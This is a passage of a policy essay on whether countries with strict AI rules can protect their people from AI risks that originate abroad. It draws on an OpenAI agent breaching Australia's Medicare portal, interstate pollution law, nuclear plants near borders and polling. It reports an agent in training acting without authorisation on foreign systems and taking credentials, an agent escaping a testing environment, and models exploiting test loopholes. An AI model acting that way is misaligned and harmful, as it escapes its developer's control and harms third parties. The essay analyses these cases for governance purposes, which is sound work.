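The Australian government also learned of the breach very late. OpenAI found it while reviewing "billions" of old training runs, after its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before emailing the government, at an address meant for tips from the public. In early September, after OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, Marles travelled to California to meet OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and other technology executives about working together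 on frontier models. Good relations with a developer evidently didn't guarantee prompt notice, though Altman may not have known about the breach at the time.

Australian officials were slow too. They didn't open the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But for about 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI sent the email, the company hadn't noticed what its own agent had done. A legal duty to notify other governments could have shortened only the remaining 29 days, unless it also required the company to monitor its agents more closely.

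The notice may also have been wrong. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the agent took login credentials. If she is right, officials initially had to assess the danger from a description that left out an important part of it.

The case's value as evidence of greater dangers is debatable. Albanese said there was "no evidence there's any harm". The case shows that an AI system under development in one country can act on another country's government systems, but not that such a system could shut down a hospital or cause a catastrophe.

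Strict countries may still have a defence, since better security at home might have kept this agent out, whatever the rules in California were. Marles compared the portal's security to a fence that was not "particularly high", and the government has since closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, covers the government's own cyber security as well as the reporting of incidents.

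It is also unclear whether a stricter American law would have prevented the breach. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets developers write their own safety frameworks and focuses on disasters far worse than this breach. A licensing test limited to whether a model could help make weapons would also have missed the problem. A requirement to keep agents in training off the live internet might have worked, if the company had followed it. OpenAI says its models took actions it "did not intend", so its control over them failed.

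### Loss of control during development

A more capable system could escape its developer's control altogether. Bengio and colleagues define "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The Medicare breach doesn't fit this definition because nothing suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop the agent.

A country with strict rules cannot block this danger at its border, because the system could escape before its developer tried to sell or publish it. The country can prevent dangerous training on its own territory, but it cannot inspect a foreign laboratory unless the host government or the developer allows it, and it may not know about the training.

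In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Their evidence ended in December 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. In the Medicare case, an agent acted without authorisation on another country's systems, and its developer apparently didn't notice for nearly two months. A developer that discovers its agents' behaviour only by searching old records cannot be relied on to stop a more dangerous agent in time.

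### Developers that move and governments that loosen their rules

A strict law may change where developers do dangerous work. If a laboratory moves to a country with looser rules to avoid the law, people in the country it left are still exposed to its mistakes, but their government has less power to inspect it.

Whether they end up worse off depends on how many laboratories leave and how much more dangerous those become. Suppose a country has several equally dangerous laboratories, and a new law leads some of them to leave. The risk from each laboratory that stays falls by 90 percent, and the risk from each one that leaves doubles. The total risk still falls if fewer than about 47 percent leave. If moving didn't make laboratories more dangerous, the law would reduce the total risk unless every laboratory left.

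There is little evidence that safety laws drive frontier developers abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still based in California after almost a year of SB 53, but the law requires too little to be a good test. Developers also consider other factors when deciding where to build. Australia attracts data centre projects because of its land and renewable energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). A developer that left France for a permissive country would escape French control over its laboratory, but the EU's AI Act would still apply to the products it sold in Europe.

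Governments may loosen their rules before any companies leave. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, as part of a package to make European companies more competitive. This shows that competition can weaken strict rules, but the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, stayed in force.

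Australia moved in the other direction. Pearlman reports that Albanese had been trying to attract AI investment when the Medicare breach came to light. His government still responded with plans for an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). One embarrassing incident was enough to overcome the pressure to compete, at least to the point of announcing a law.

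### Observed harm and forecasts

The argument for protecting people abroad depends most on dangers that have not yet caused a disaster. The table separates what Bengio and colleagues report as observed from what is still forecast or unknown.

| Danger | Observed by December 2025 | Forecast or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images | Well-documented harm to victims | How common and how severe the harm is |
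| Manipulation | Some real use; as persuasive as human writing in experiments | Whether it will become widespread |
| Cyberattacks | Real operations by criminals and groups associated with states | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | Expert-level results in tests of relevant knowledge | Whether AI would enable a novice to make a weapon |
| Loss of control | Models exploiting loopholes in tests | Whether future systems will escape control |

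The evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons comes from tests and company precautions, not from actual attacks. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The safeguards show that the companies took the danger seriously, but the companies' uncertainty is weak evidence that the models will give novices that help.

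Studies of whether AI helps people with the actual work of making a weapon have had mixed results. Researchers usually give participants harmless tasks that resemble steps in that work, and compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that one recent study found substantial help from models without safeguards, while earlier ones found small effects or none. The earlier studies had few participants and used weaker models. Even with good advice, a novice would have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

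If someone did make such a weapon, a strict country could limit the damage with better ventilation and vaccines, which would protect its people wherever the virus came from. Bengio and colleagues also describe efforts to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that attackers cannot simply buy what they need. A country can require this of its own suppliers, but an attacker may order from a country that doesn't.

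None of these defences would make a country safe from a pandemic, but they could greatly reduce deaths. If they halved the deaths in the hypothetical case, the neighbour would expect 2.5 deaths a year from the project instead of 5. The neighbour's taxpayers would still have to pay for the defences, so they would bear part of the project's cost.

### Evidence that would change the answer

There is already strong evidence that countries with strict AI rules cannot block misuse abroad, open-weight models or foreign agents. Much less is known about how far they can limit the damage. The claim that these countries cannot protect themselves is therefore well supported only if it means that they cannot block the danger.

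The Medicare portal was an easy target, so the breach is weak evidence of whether agents could get into a hospital network that professionals have recently secured. Controlled trials against well-defended systems would help answer that question. If agents regularly got in, a strict country could not rely on good security at home, but if they usually failed, each country could prevent much of this danger itself.

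For biological weapons, the most useful study would have a large group of novices do harmless laboratory work with the help of an open-weight model without safeguards, and compare their results with those of people who had only the internet. A large improvement would strengthen the case that strict countries are exposed to other countries' decisions to allow such releases, while a small improvement would weaken it, but researchers would have to repeat the study as models improved.

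The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's dangerous ability also matters, because countries can prepare in the meantime. A health ministry with two years' warning could improve hospital ventilation and prepare vaccines, but with two months it could do little more than warn people.

Strict countries would be better protected from AI risks that originate abroad if developers applied the strictest market's rules to all their work. A company that tests its products thoroughly for European customers might find it simplest to test its internal models the same way. The Medicare agent is evidence against this, since OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products. Records of how other companies treat their internal models would show whether that was typical.

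Better records would also show how often agents act on foreign systems without permission. OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because an incident elsewhere led it to search its old training runs. If other developers searched as thoroughly and found nothing similar, the Medicare case would look more like one company's failure than a general danger. But if they found many more breaches, governments that have received no warning could not assume that nothing had happened.

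## Comparisons with local government and where they fail

Defenders of national choice argue that countries should put up with some of the consequences of one another's AI rules, as neighbouring towns and states already do with local laws on zoning, guns and speed limits. A county that bans alcohol sales, for example, still has residents who drink in the next county and drive home, yet few people think the next county needs the dry county's permission to have bars.

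Local variation can satisfy more people than a single rule. Suppose Eastfield and Westfield have 100 voters each and must decide whether bars may stay open until 3 a.m. In Eastfield 80 are in favour, and in Westfield 30. If both towns must share one rule, late opening wins by 110 votes to 90, and 90 people are disappointed. If each town decides for itself, Eastfield allows late opening, Westfield doesn't, and only 50 people are disappointed.

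Now suppose the towns vote in the same numbers on a fireworks factory, which could blow up both towns but would employ only the host town's residents. Eastfield builds one and Westfield refuses. Westfield's 70 opponents are in danger anyway, and its 30 supporters have no jobs. With Eastfield's 20 opponents, 120 people are disappointed, more than under a single rule. Local voting gives more people what they want only if each town's decision mostly affects the town itself.

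Congress has treated some local differences according to whether their risks cross state lines. It set a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel, but gave the decision back to the states in 1995. Fast driving in Montana mostly endangers people on Montana's roads. But when states had different drinking ages, teenagers drove across state lines to drink, and some crashed on the way home. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied.

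Guns are the best example for a defender of permissive AI rules, because criminals in one state use weapons that dealers sold lawfully in another. Chicago's 2017 gun trace report found that about 60 percent of the crime guns police recovered came from outside Illinois, and about a fifth from Indiana. Illinois has to tolerate much of this inflow. But federal law forbids dealers to sell handguns to residents of other states, and people in Illinois can vote for members of Congress who would tighten that law.

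### Moving to a better town

Economists often explain the value of local variation with a model from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956). Governments find it hard to learn how much people want public services, because anyone who expects to pay for a service has a reason to understate their interest in it. Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want when they move. A family with children chooses a town with good schools, and a golfer chooses one with a municipal course. The more towns there are and the more they differ, the closer each person can get to the services they want.

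Tiebout assumes that people know what each town offers and can move freely. He even supposes everyone lives on dividends, so nobody has to stay near a job. He also assumes that one town's services neither help nor harm another town. When he drops the last assumption, he observes that a community gains if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and loses if its neighbour has poor policing. If such effects are large enough, he writes, "some form of integration may be indicated", and he gives the state police and the FBI as examples. The theory behind local choice therefore supports a joint authority for dangers like those of frontier AI.

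Tiebout thought his argument applied less strongly to American states than to towns. It is weaker still for countries, since there are fewer of them and most people cannot easily move to another one. Someone who moved from Nairobi to Geneva to escape the risks of a permissive American AI law would be just as exposed to an engineered virus.

Tiebout does give the permissive country one good objection. He says a town could object to merging its police into a metropolitan force if the merger would leave it with less protection. A country that lost some of its project's medical benefits under common AI rules could object on the same grounds. Tiebout's theory cannot settle whether the neighbours' extra safety is worth that loss, because it has no way to weigh one community's welfare against another's.

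Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that even for local government, a rigorous form of the theory needs special assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private". In several more realistic examples, people either kept moving indefinitely or settled into an arrangement that left everyone worse off than they could have been. Families do choose towns for their schools, but their choices need not produce the best set of towns.

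### The condition in Brandeis's sentence

Lawyers prefer to quote Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it illegal to sell ice without a state licence, because the majority considered selling ice an essentially private business. Brandeis wrote that a courageous state could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country", a condition that the popular phrase "laboratories of democracy" leaves out.

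Brandeis was defending a state that wanted to regulate more, and the reference article *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* connects his dissent with his support for a larger government role in the economy. Experiments with stricter AI rules usually meet his condition that they not put the rest of the country at risk. If California's SB 53 turns out to be useless, developers will have wasted some money on paperwork. A strict law could harm other states by delaying a cure, but SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing any model. If a state tries weak rules for models that can help design viruses, a failure could kill people in every other state.

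Such an experiment would also teach very little. The hypothetical project would almost certainly get through ten years safely if its yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, but it would still have a 99 percent chance of doing so if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000. A parliament that cited the project's clean record would therefore have almost no evidence about which figure was right. States can learn quickly from one another about audits and incident reports, whose costs and results appear every year, but not about how often rare disasters happen.

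The states' experiments so far have been cautious. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones, which largely mirror what the industry already does, became law.

### Pollution between American states

In January 1900, Chicago opened a canal that carried its sewage away from Lake Michigan, where the city got its drinking water, and towards the Mississippi and St. Louis. The Illinois legislature had authorised the project. Missouri blamed the sewage for typhoid and sued in the Supreme Court, which agreed to hear the case. In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes found the evidence too weak. Experts disagreed about whether typhoid bacteria could survive about 350 miles of river, and Missouri's own towns also emptied sewage into the Mississippi.

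Georgia did better a year later. Fumes from two copper works across the border in Tennessee were killing its forests and crops. Tennessee farmers had already asked their state's highest court to close the works, but it awarded them damages instead, partly because the county depended on the mines. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an order against the companies if they did not control the fumes. Holmes wrote that the states had given up the right to stop outside nuisances by force when they joined the union, but "they did not thereby agree to submit to whatever might be done". He added that "the alternative to force is a suit in this court".

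He describes a bargain in which states gave up force in return for a court to judge their disputes. In the United Nations Charter, countries also promised not to use force against one another, apart from exceptions such as self-defence, but they did not create a court that every country must obey.

Congress later gave most of the work of controlling interstate air pollution to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Clean Air Act's "good neighbor" provision, a state may not let its polluters contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet national air standards. Each state writes its own plan, and the EPA can impose a federal one if the state's plan is inadequate.

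*EPA v. EME Homer City* (2014) was about how to divide the burden of cutting pollution when many states pollute many others. The EPA excused states whose contribution fell below 1 percent of the national standard. It required the rest to make every cut their power plants could make for less than a set price per ton, so states with dirtier plants generally had to do more. The Supreme Court upheld this method 6 to 2. Countries could similarly ignore frontier AI projects that add a negligible amount to the combined risk, and require all others to take any precaution that costs less than an agreed sum per life it is expected to save. But hardly anyone can estimate how much a given precaution reduces the chance of an AI disaster, whereas regulators can measure ozone.

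A shared higher authority does not always protect people from a neighboring state's pollution. In 2023 the EPA rejected 21 states' plans for limiting ozone-forming pollution that crosses state lines, and imposed its own limits on 23 states. Lower courts blocked the rejections for a dozen states. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court then suspended the limits by 5 votes to 4, because the agency had probably failed to explain why they still made sense for the remaining states. By then, downwind states had waited nine years for protection under an air standard set in 2015.

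The polluting state's own approval did not decide what its neighbours had to accept in any of these disputes. Missouri lost because its evidence was poor, and the downwind states lost in 2024 because of a gap in the EPA's reasoning. Illinois voters' support for the canal would not have saved it if Missouri had proved its case.

### Six conditions for local differences

People accept differences between towns and states partly because certain conditions usually hold. The table compares these conditions with those between countries, first for ordinary harms from AI, such as a faulty medical chatbot or a small data breach, and then for catastrophic risks.

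| Condition | Towns and US states | Countries, ordinary AI harms | Countries, catastrophic AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays mostly local | Usually | Often, if people can refuse the product | No |
| People can leave | Yes, at a cost | Few can, but refusing the product may be enough | No |
| A common legislature and courts stand above both sides | Yes | No | No |
| Losers can receive compensation | Usually | Often, if a court will hear them | No, or very little |
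| Governments can reverse mistakes | Usually | Usually, but not after an open-weight release | No |
| Neighbours share a citizenship | Yes | No | No |

Most pairs of countries have no common authority or common citizenship, whatever the AI risk. The Medicare breach did little damage, but Australians still could not vote for any legislature that could change the rules in California. Oweke argues that differing national rules also make it harder for governments and companies to agree on who is responsible when harm crosses a border. Members of the European Union are a partial exception. French and German voters elect a common parliament, and a common court can rule against both governments, so France and Germany are more like two American states than the United States and Kenya are.

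Shared citizenship makes one-sided losses easier to accept. A state that suffers from its neighbour's gun laws may receive federal disaster relief partly paid for by that neighbour's taxpayers, and its residents can move to the neighbouring state and vote there. A Kenyan affected by California's AI rules has no right to move to California or vote there.

Compensation and reversal usually work unless the harm is catastrophic. A developer can pay a patient whom its chatbot misled, and a ministry can withdraw the chatbot, but neither remedy helps people who have died in a pandemic. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can recall one after its release, even if it is only moderately harmful.

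A missing condition matters less when another can make up for it. If the harm stays local, outsiders don't need a court. If some of it crosses the border, a payment may be enough, and if no payment would be adequate, a common legislature can forbid the activity beforehand. The comparison with local government therefore works well for chatbots in schools, where each country's choice mostly affects its own pupils. It is also somewhat useful for incidents like the Medicare breach, where the damage was small and repairable. It fails for catastrophic risks because none of the six conditions holds.

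A defender could answer that American states don't meet all the conditions either. When someone in Chicago dies from a gun that a dealer sold in Indiana, the harm has crossed a border and nobody can reverse it. That is true, but it leaves Congress and shared citizenship as the main reasons for Illinois to accept Indiana's choice. The comparison therefore relies heavily on two things that the United States and Kenya don't share.

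### Whether federal law should override state AI laws

Inside the United States, Congress is a common authority over AI and can override, or preempt, state laws. Politicians disagree about how it should use this power. It can set a floor, which is a national minimum that every state must meet but may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops states from passing stricter rules.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal requirements for frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and blocked some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the draft "replaces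 a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Readers of the draft disagreed about which laws it would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which quotes Haworth, reported that the state frontier laws would survive. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the wording could preempt all three.

The sponsors tried again on 23 July, joined by the Republican Scott Franklin. Their FRONTIER Act would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Trahan's office published a statement in support that mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Nat Purser of AVERI, a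 group that works on AI auditing, praised the new bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases.

The senators' September draft bill would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Negotiations had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats will have a Senate majority from January, and Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, expect AI to be among the Senate's most important issues. But the president, who favours light rules, could still veto any bill (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

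The comparison with local government strongly supports letting Congress set AI safety rules. A Nevadan put at risk by a California laboratory has no vote for California's legislature, but can vote for Congress, sue in federal court and move to California. If Congress set a federal standard, everyone in the country whom the laboratory puts at risk would be represented in the decision.

That argument supports a federal minimum better than a federal maximum. If Congress only wanted to protect Nevadans, it could set a minimum and let California be stricter. The best additional argument for a maximum is that strict laws also affect people in other states. A developer that trains one model for the whole country may have to follow California's rules everywhere, so Californians would in effect be choosing for Texans. If Congress overrode California for that reason, Californians would have been outvoted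 in a body they help elect, which is a much weaker grievance than having no vote at all.

While Congress debates, federal courts can hear both sides of a dispute over a state's AI rules. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI's federal lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Minnesota and xAI will both have to obey the court's decision. Kenya could not bring a similar case against the United States without American consent.

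OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which states develop the rules first and Congress then adopts what they agree on, overriding state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep experimenting with their own rules on matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. This division roughly follows where the harm falls, as it should under Tiebout's theory. OpenAI has a commercial interest in one set of rules instead of fifty, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

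If frontier AI is too dangerous to leave to California because a disaster would reach Nevada, then it is also too dangerous to leave to the United States, because the disaster would also reach Kenya. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. It describes the most important safety challenges as national and often international, and it wants democratic countries to develop compatible rules and coordinate their responses to serious incidents. But it wouldn't give any international body power over American developers, and even the federal evaluator in its plan could only recommend changes to a model, not block its release.

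The White House has the same difficulty, since it rejects global governance but, according to Oweke, favours federal legislation over separate state laws. The usual reply is that nobody elects a world regulator. That is a fair reason to trust Congress more, but the danger still extends to other countries.

For people abroad, the content of American law matters more than which level of government writes it. A federal law that overrode SB 53 but allowed officials to block dangerous models would probably protect Kenyans better than SB 53 does. A weak federal law that barred states from setting stricter rules would protect them less, and Kenyans would have no vote on either law.

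### Nuclear plants near borders

A nuclear power station near a border is a closer comparison than a bar or a speed limit. A serious accident is unlikely, but it could harm people in a country that had no vote on the plant, and the two countries may have no common legislature. European countries deal with such projects mainly through the Espoo Convention of 1991. It requires much the same steps as the International Law Commission's draft articles, including assessing the harm abroad and hearing the citizens of the countries at risk, and also gives neighbours no veto. Unlike the draft articles, the convention is a binding treaty, and a committee reviews complaints that members have broken it. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China is not a party.

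Belarus built a nuclear plant at Astravets, about 20 kilometres from Lithuania and 50 from its capital, Vilnius. Lithuania complained to the committee in 2011. The next year, in an advisory referendum, more than 60 percent of Lithuanian voters rejected a new nuclear plant in their own country, but their vote couldn't stop the Belarusian one. In 2019 the convention's members found that Belarus had broken its obligations, partly because it had not properly explained why it chose Astravets over other sites. By then the first reactor was nearly finished, and it began supplying electricity in November 2020.

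Lithuania had once exposed its own neighbours to a similar risk. Its Ignalina plant, which used the same type of reactor as Chernobyl, stood near the borders with Belarus and Latvia. The European Union made closing it a condition of membership. In a 2008 referendum, about nine in ten voters wanted to keep it running longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Lithuania closed the plant at the end of 2009 anyway. Lithuania's wish to join the EU had given the union leverage that the Espoo procedure lacked over Belarus at Astravets.

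Belarus is not a democracy, so Astravets can't show whether a fair vote would have given Lithuania a reason to accept the plant. The Temelín plant in the Czech Republic is a better test. Austrians had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, but an elected Czech government decided to finish Temelín, about 60 kilometres from Austria. With help from the European Commission, the two governments agreed on safety measures in 2000. Some Austrians still wanted to stop the plant, and the province of Upper Austria sued its operator in an Austrian court. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not treat an officially authorised Czech plant worse than an authorised Austrian one. The plant kept running, but the Czech government had to negotiate over its safety, and a court with authority over both countries decided the legal question.

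Frontier AI is harder to manage than any of these plants. Radiation usually becomes less dangerous with distance, so officials can identify the countries most at risk. A reactor stays in one place, and engineers have decades of operating records from similar ones. Its operator can also shut it down, although the fuel remains dangerous. None of this holds for an open-weight model that strangers have copied. If Vilnius was entitled to an assessment and a proper explanation, people exposed to a frontier project have at least as good a claim to both.

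However, consultation could change an AI project more easily than a power station. When the Espoo members ruled against Belarus, moving the plant would have meant abandoning billions of dollars' worth of construction. An AI developer can still add tests, delay a release or keep a model's parameters private after training has finished, provided that other countries hear about the model in time to ask for these changes.

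## Whether today's permissive rules were democratically chosen

An elected Czech government decided to finish the Temelín nuclear plant, so Czechs who disliked the plant knew whom to vote against. Congress has never voted on a licensing system for frontier AI, so Americans who want one can't say who decided against it. Defenders of national choice argue that a fair vote should settle how much AI risk a country accepts. Without such a vote, their argument supports the rules the country might have chosen in one, which may differ from the rules it has.

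### What a democratic choice requires

A country has chosen its AI rules democratically if the decision meets three conditions. First, officials whom voters can remove must have made it, since otherwise it isn't the voters' own decision. Second, the public must have known roughly what was at stake, since voters haven't accepted a danger they don't understand. Third, voters must still be able to reverse the decision, so that the losing side can try to change it at a later election.

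Häggström's conditions for collective consent are more demanding. He requires well-informed voters and elections centred on AI risk, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition held.

Hardly any policy would meet that standard. Few voters understand how central banks set interest rates, and vaccine approvals don't decide elections, yet most people accept both as legitimate. Häggström could answer that the standard should be higher when the stakes are higher. Many countries already require more than an ordinary vote for decisions that are hard to undo, such as amending the constitution.

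Good results can't replace a democratic decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept power as rightful when they can see that institutions they recognise wrote the rules, can follow the reasons for those rules, and can contest the results. This describes what people believe about a process, which can differ from whether it was fair. But his point applies to fairness as well as belief. Even if a model never harmed anyone, that would not show that its developer had the authority to take the risk.

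### How governments adopted their rules

| Rule | Who adopted it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | The elected European Parliament and the member governments, 2024 | The same bodies, on a proposal from the European Commission |
| California: SB 53 | Legislature and governor, 2025 | Legislature and governor, or voters by ballot initiative |
| New York: RAISE Act | Legislature and governor, final version 2026 | Legislature and governor |
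| Illinois: SB 315 | Legislature and governor, 2026 | Legislature and governor |
| US: executive orders on AI, 2023 and 2025 | The president alone | Any later president |
| US: White House accord | The president and six companies, 2026 | Any signatory, since it is voluntary |
| China: Interim Measures | Seven government agencies, 2023 | The agencies or the Communist Party leadership |

The four statutes have the clearest democratic origins, and all of them restrict developers. They also limit how far those restrictions go, and elected officials chose some of the limits deliberately. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. A Kenyan who finds SB 53 too weak therefore cannot fairly complain that California's elected officials never considered a stricter law.

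The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, but its members had won their seats in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Risse points out in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that legislators added the rules on general-purpose models relatively late. No voter in 2019 could have had those rules in mind. Europeans have since elected a new parliament, so they have at least had a chance to punish the members who voted for the Act.

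Even if the American state laws were passed through a fair legislative process, they let each company write its own safety framework, so elected officials decided who would set the level of risk but didn't set it themselves. Abiri observes that social media companies tried to gain authority by imitating public institutions, as Meta did with its court-like Oversight Board. He concludes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". Even an excellent company framework therefore allows a level of risk that no electorate chose.

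Presidents have made most of the federal decisions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, within days of taking office, and issued an order that, in Risse's account, changed the government's role from governing AI to enabling it.

Defenders can fairly point out that the 2024 Republican platform told voters the party would repeal Biden's order, and Trump repealed it after he won. That gives him a mandate for ending the reporting requirement, but a weaker one for exposing people to catastrophic risk, which was hardly an issue in that election. Executive orders are also easy to reverse, but that is because they don't go through the legislature.

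### Whether failing to legislate is a choice

The Senate has taken one clear vote on who should regulate AI, in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That let states regulate AI, but it doesn't show whether senators think the federal government should do so too.

A legislature that debates a licensing bill, hears the evidence and votes it down has chosen to do nothing, and voters can hold its members accountable for that choice. When negotiations stall, the rules can stay the same without such a decision. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so even if 59 senators wanted to require licences for frontier models, developers would continue without them.

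Such a deadlock leaves the existing law in place. American companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, and that requirement would remain if senators could not agree on a new drug law. Frontier AI has no such requirement, so the same disagreement leaves developers free to release models without approval. Identical votes would therefore produce a strict policy on medicines and a permissive one on AI, and we could not infer from either policy what most senators wanted.

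A defender may answer that voters could replace senators who fail to act, and that keeping them is a kind of consent. This argument is more plausible for an old, familiar problem than for one that has changed as fast as AI. Two years ago, few voters had any reason to ask a candidate about AI agents that break into foreign databases.

A country can breach its duty to prevent transboundary harm by failing to act, so it can be responsible for a risk its citizens never agreed to take.

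### What the polls say

Polls can test the claim that permissive rules reflect a public that is bold about AI, though they cannot replace an election. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how people feel about AI, and AP-NORC asked about the pace of its development, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Two other pollsters asked about regulation, and both have interests of their own. Navigator Research, which published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a progressive polling project, and Anthropic (2026) develops frontier models and campaigns for some regulation of them.

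| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly | 64% too quickly, about 25% at the right pace, 8% too slowly |
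| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Whether they want more or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
| Anthropic | 51,993 people in the US aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whether government should be involved in developing and regulating AI | 71% yes |

The agreement crosses party lines. Navigator Research found that 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation, although a Republican president had removed some. These figures show little sign of an American majority willing to take risks with AI.

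But people who want more regulation may not be thinking of pandemics or loss of control. When Anthropic asked where government should act, respondents most often chose privacy and child safety. Only 27 percent put slowing AI development for safety among the three best ways to ensure AI benefits humanity, while 48 percent named curing diseases among their three greatest hopes for AI. None of these polls included a question about how many cures people would give up to avoid a disaster, which is the choice voters face in the hypothetical case.

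Voters may also disagree with developers about what the AI they are permitting will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the Anthropic staff surveyed expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August.

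This bears on whether the electorate is informed. If the staff are right, most Americans who accept today's rules do so expecting a weaker technology than the one that is coming. The staff could be wrong, since people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. Even if they are right, the survey can't show that the public underestimates the risk, because it covered AI's abilities and not its dangers.

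Voters also lack information that developers and officials have. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, and Australians learned of the Medicare breach three months after it happened. Voters who hear about failures late, or never, can't easily judge whether the rules are too loose.

Australians are among the people exposed to those rules. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked them to weigh AI's potential benefits against its potential risks to society. In the poll, published in June, 64 percent said the risks outweigh the benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024. The institute surveyed 2,013 people from 2 to 15 March (Property Update, 2026), so the breach, which came later, cannot explain the result.

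The figure depends on the survey. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46 percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Its interviews took place from 20 to 28 January (Calabrese, 2026, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*). Opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points in about six weeks, so differences in wording or method probably explain most of the gap. Neither survey asked Australians about American rules.

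European opinion seems closer to European law. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in February 2025, 84 percent of respondents said AI in the workplace needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This result supports regulating employers' software more than any particular rule for frontier models.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterms of November 2026 came closer to meeting Häggström's first condition than any earlier national election. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described them beforehand as the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

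Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), but opposing a data centre is different from opposing catastrophic risk. Data centres use land, water and electricity near people's homes, so someone can oppose one in their own county without caring about the safety of the models inside it. If the company builds it in another state or country and trains the same model there, the danger to Kenya is unchanged.

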